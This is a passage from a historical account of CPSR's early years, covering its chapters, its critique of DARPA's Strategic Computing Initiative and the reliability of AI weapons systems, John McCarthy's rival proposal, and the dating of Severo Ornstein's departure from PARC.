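CPSR's first chapters appeared in cities where computer professionals already had strong ties to the Palo Alto group, a pattern that suited a new organization with little money. Researchers moved between a few universities and laboratories and kept in touch with former colleagues. Ornstein, for example, had spent years at laboratories around Boston before he came to PARC.

Only two chapters are firmly documented for 1983. Palo Alto had Suchman and Larson as directors, and San Jose had at least one member, Hubbard, who argued with the editors. A Boston chapter existed by 1987, when one of its members, Steve Berlin, was touring the country with CPSR's slide show on the risks of computers in war. Finn and DuPont do not say when that chapter began or who founded it. They write that chapters "quickly emerged," which suggests there were others by the end of 1984, but do not list them.

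The size of CPSR's membership in these years is just as uncertain. Finn and DuPont's figures, 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members, are for 1988 and 1989, after several years of public argument over missile defense. CPSR must have been much smaller in 1984. In May of that year, a writer named Segerdal wrote in the trade magazine *Computing* that CPSR was "the most interesting and fastest growing of all such organizations." This is good evidence that people outside California had noticed the group, but weak evidence of its size, because a new organization can grow fast and still have few members.

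The article's title praised CPSR for "taking a moral stand," although the group's leaders wanted its public arguments to be technical. Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR's technical arguments about whether the machines would work made it stand out from the many organizations that questioned the ethics of the arms race.

CPSR had copied its chapter structure from PSR, the doctors' organization. Under this structure, a local group could start without waiting for approval or money from California, and people could work on subjects they knew.

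Ornstein later thought the structure had suited doctors better. He told the Computer History Museum in 2015 that every town has doctors, but computer people were concentrated around Palo Alto, in Boston and in perhaps a couple of other places. In 2018 he told Finn and DuPont that small chapters outside the main centers would not hold together.

A 1985 letter in Science for the People, a magazine of left-wing scientists, mentions "a huge gathering" that Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) had organized in Los Angeles to hear Herbert York, a physicist who had once directed a nuclear weapons laboratory. But Los Angeles also had many computer professionals, so geography cannot fully explain the difference between PSR and CPSR. PSR was also about twenty years older, and patients already trusted their doctors.

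Ornstein's criticism also depends on whom he counted as a computer professional. When one of the 2015 interviewers suggested that he meant researchers rather than "someone running a computer center," he agreed. By the early 1980s banks, hospitals, universities and state governments across the country employed programmers, so an organization that had recruited them seriously would have had potential members in Montana. It would also have had fewer members who could speak with authority about the limits of large military systems, and CPSR's public arguments depended on that authority. The personal ties that helped the first chapters form probably made the problem worse, because researchers mostly knew other researchers.

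### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 to advance artificial intelligence and everything it would run on, from the circuits to the software and the interface. The plan named three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to assist the pilot of a combat aircraft, and a system to help manage an aircraft carrier battle group.

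According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, historians of the program whom Finn and DuPont cite, DARPA's managers included the applications to satisfy generals and to justify the spending to Congress. The program cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Many of the researchers it funded were probably more interested in the computer science than in the weapons.

None of the three applications was a system for launching nuclear missiles, so in criticizing the program CPSR went beyond the subject that Suchman and Larson had set for its public comments in 1983. A strict reader of the rules could have called this another case of drift. The program was still connected to that subject, because the claim that computers are unreliable in situations their designers did not foresee applied to weapons of every kind.

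Ornstein, Suchman and Brian Cantwell Smith made this case late in 1984 in "Strategic Computing," published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project. They wrote that artificial intelligence systems, "like all computer systems," may "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations." They called this a "fundamental limit on their reliability" and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

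The comparison with all other computer systems is important. An enthusiast could say that ordinary programs fail in unfamiliar situations because they follow fixed rules, and that an intelligent program would instead reason about what was happening. The three authors denied that artificial intelligence would escape the problem. A program that reasons still works from the facts and rules its designers gave it, and war is full of events that no designer thought to include. An autonomous vehicle might handle every kind of road in its tests and then meet a crowd of refugees. (The example is not theirs.)

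The argument is strongest against a machine that acts alone, with no time for anyone to correct it. It is weaker against a system that only advises, because a pilot who has time to notice bad advice can ignore it. In a fast air battle the pilot may not have that time, and a pilot who has learned to trust the system may not check. The distinction between advising and deciding therefore helps the program's supporters somewhat, but less than it first appears to.

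Another weakness is that the military could test these applications, whereas it could not test a nuclear command system. The army could drive a vehicle across a desert a thousand times, and the air force could fly mock battles. These tests would reveal many failures, though not all, and engineers could then make repairs. The word "fundamental" was meant to answer this objection, since such a limit would remain after any number of repairs, but it does not establish how often the remaining failures would occur.

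People also act badly in situations they did not expect. Anyone who concludes that a person should decide must believe that people handle surprises better than programs do, or at least that people's mistakes are easier to catch. The false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980 supported this belief, because officers recognized that the computers were wrong. The belief was a reasonable basis for caution in 1984, when artificial intelligence programs worked only in narrow areas.

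The article ruled out a use of the technology but did not object to the research, so a scientist could agree with it entirely and still apply for DARPA funding. CPSR's members were less sure of their position on the funding itself. Finn and DuPont write that the members "uneasily opposed" military funding for artificial intelligence. They feared that the program would direct the field toward military goals, but their field had been built largely with military money.

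### The case for the program

The initiative had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC. DARPA's managers had long experience of funding computer research, including the work that produced the ARPAnet, and researchers had good reason to expect that the new money would also produce useful general knowledge. Lynn Conway, a PARC researcher until 1983, was a more recent personal link to the agency than Robert Taylor. IEEE Spectrum lists her as having recently managed computer research at DARPA.

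In 1985, Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at PARC, published an assessment of the program, "Strategic Computing at DARPA," in *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the American computing profession. Finn and DuPont cite it for the view that the program could change computer science research for generations, which they say was exactly what CPSR feared. Both sides therefore expected the program to be very influential, but supporters thought it would pay for ambitious work that nobody else would fund, while critics thought military needs would decide which work qualified.

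The supporters' best practical point was that no comparable civilian money existed. Ornstein largely conceded this in 2015, when he told the Computer History Museum that the field would have developed much more slowly without the Defense Department's spending in the 1960s and 1970s, and that military research was what Congress could be persuaded to pay for. He said an average senator knew little about the possible uses of computers, but "if you said you could bomb them better," that would get attention.

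This is close to Roland and Shiman's explanation of the three applications, and it suggests that some of the military purpose was for show. But Congress and the generals had been promised weapons and could reasonably expect some. A researcher who took the money for the science still helped make that promise believable. Chapman, a former Green Beret, later wanted to move the government's support for computing to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. That would have answered the objection to military control if Congress had been willing to provide the money.

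Neither Stefik's case nor Ornstein's concession addresses the argument about reliability, because a program can be excellent for computer science and still produce systems that should not make decisions in battle. Colleagues in the same building could read the same plan and reach opposite conclusions partly because much of their disagreement was about different questions.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in March 1983, added to the argument. People easily confused it with the Strategic Computing Initiative because of their similar names, and CPSR tried to explain the difference. DARPA ran the computing program, while a separate Pentagon organization ran the far larger missile defense program. By October 1984, estimates of the cost of a complete missile shield had reached $400 billion or more.

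Missile defense offered CPSR a much better target for criticism, since a missile defense system's computers would have to work the first time in a real nuclear attack. Ornstein recalls in his memoir that the issue divided colleagues and that CPSR arranged many of the public debates about it, but he gives no dates for the debates. The 1984 newsletter articles that Finn and DuPont cite are about DARPA and military funding, so DARPA's computing program was probably the group's main concern that year.

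### Another group of the same name

In August 1984 someone at Stanford drafted an unsigned proposal for an organization that would promote the benefits of computers, and suggested calling it Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence," almost certainly wrote it. The file's name includes "JMC," the initials he used on Stanford's computers.

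The August 29 version of *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984) is two paragraphs long. In it, McCarthy says that computers offer many opportunities to improve society, and that computer professionals have a responsibility to recognize these and help bring them about. He complains that organizations mostly use computers to do their old work more cheaply and with less skilled staff, and seldom think creatively about how employees, customers or students could benefit. He thinks this is especially true of government and universities, which face no competition and cannot go bankrupt. He says that ideas for better uses have no adequate forum, and proposes an organization to find and promote them.

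McCarthy's December draft, also titled *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), adds a few notes on what such a group might do. One idea was to end fake medical and legal degrees by replacing paper credentials with databases. An impostor would then have to match the real doctor's recorded age, sex and eye color, and perhaps fingerprints. McCarthy also listed Dialnet, his scheme for connecting computers over ordinary telephone lines, and made a note to emphasize uses that needed no new technology.

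Neither version mentions the existing CPSR. McCarthy had very likely heard of it, since Winograd taught at the same university, PARC was close by, and the trade press had written about the group in May. He also named the file "CPSR." He may have meant the title as a criticism of people who used the words "social responsibility" only to warn about computers. He may also have been undecided about the name, since he wrote only that "we might call" the organization that. The text does not criticize the existing group, and there is no sign that he published the draft or tried to start an organization.

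Still, the draft contains a fair objection to CPSR's early program, whether or not McCarthy intended one. If professionals are responsible for the harm their work does, they are also responsible for benefits they fail to provide. CPSR's General Statement expressed concern about computers' effect on society as a whole, but in 1984 nearly all the group's public work was about what could go wrong. Its members had a good answer, that a nuclear war would make other uses of computers irrelevant, but it depended on how likely such a war was and how much a small group of computer scientists could do to prevent it.

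### Ornstein leaves PARC

Sources disagree about whether Ornstein retired from PARC in 1983 or 1984. He told the Computer History Museum that he retired at 54, an age he reached in October 1984, and the interviewer worked out the year from that. Ornstein then said it could have been either year and that he would have to check.

The earlier date has better support. In October 1985, when the event was still recent, IEEE Spectrum gave Ornstein's years at PARC as 1974 to 1983. The first year seems to be wrong, since Ornstein said he arrived in 1976. He wrote in his memoir, whose subtitle also ends in 1983, that he agreed in the late summer of 1982 to stay one more year. He was 51 then, so he would have been 52 or 53 when he left.

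Ornstein also writes in the memoir that he stayed through most of the farewell parties after Robert Taylor, the head of his laboratory, resigned in 1983 and many of the staff followed. This suggests that he retired at the end of 1983, or possibly in the first months of 1984. He also remembers retiring at almost exactly the time of a celebration in Washington for the 25th anniversary of the LINC, the laboratory computer he had helped to design. But he dates the LINC to 1962, which would put its 25th anniversary in 1987, so he must have misremembered which anniversary it was.

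The departures broke up the laboratory where CPSR had started. Taylor and many of his researchers went to a new center that Digital Equipment Corporation opened in downtown Palo Alto. Ornstein briefly considered joining them. The chapter did not necessarily lose members, since the researchers stayed in town, but after 1983 CPSR could no longer rely on reaching so many potential supporters through one company's mail system.

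Ornstein was CPSR's national chairman by October 1985. Volunteers ran the organization until it hired Chapman as executive director, probably in 1984 or 1985, since he had held the job for six years when he announced around 1990 that he was leaving. Suchman, Gould, Winograd, Smith and Ornstein, who were all active in the group before it had a name, wrote or helped write most of the newsletter and magazine articles from 1983 and 1984 that Finn and DuPont cite.
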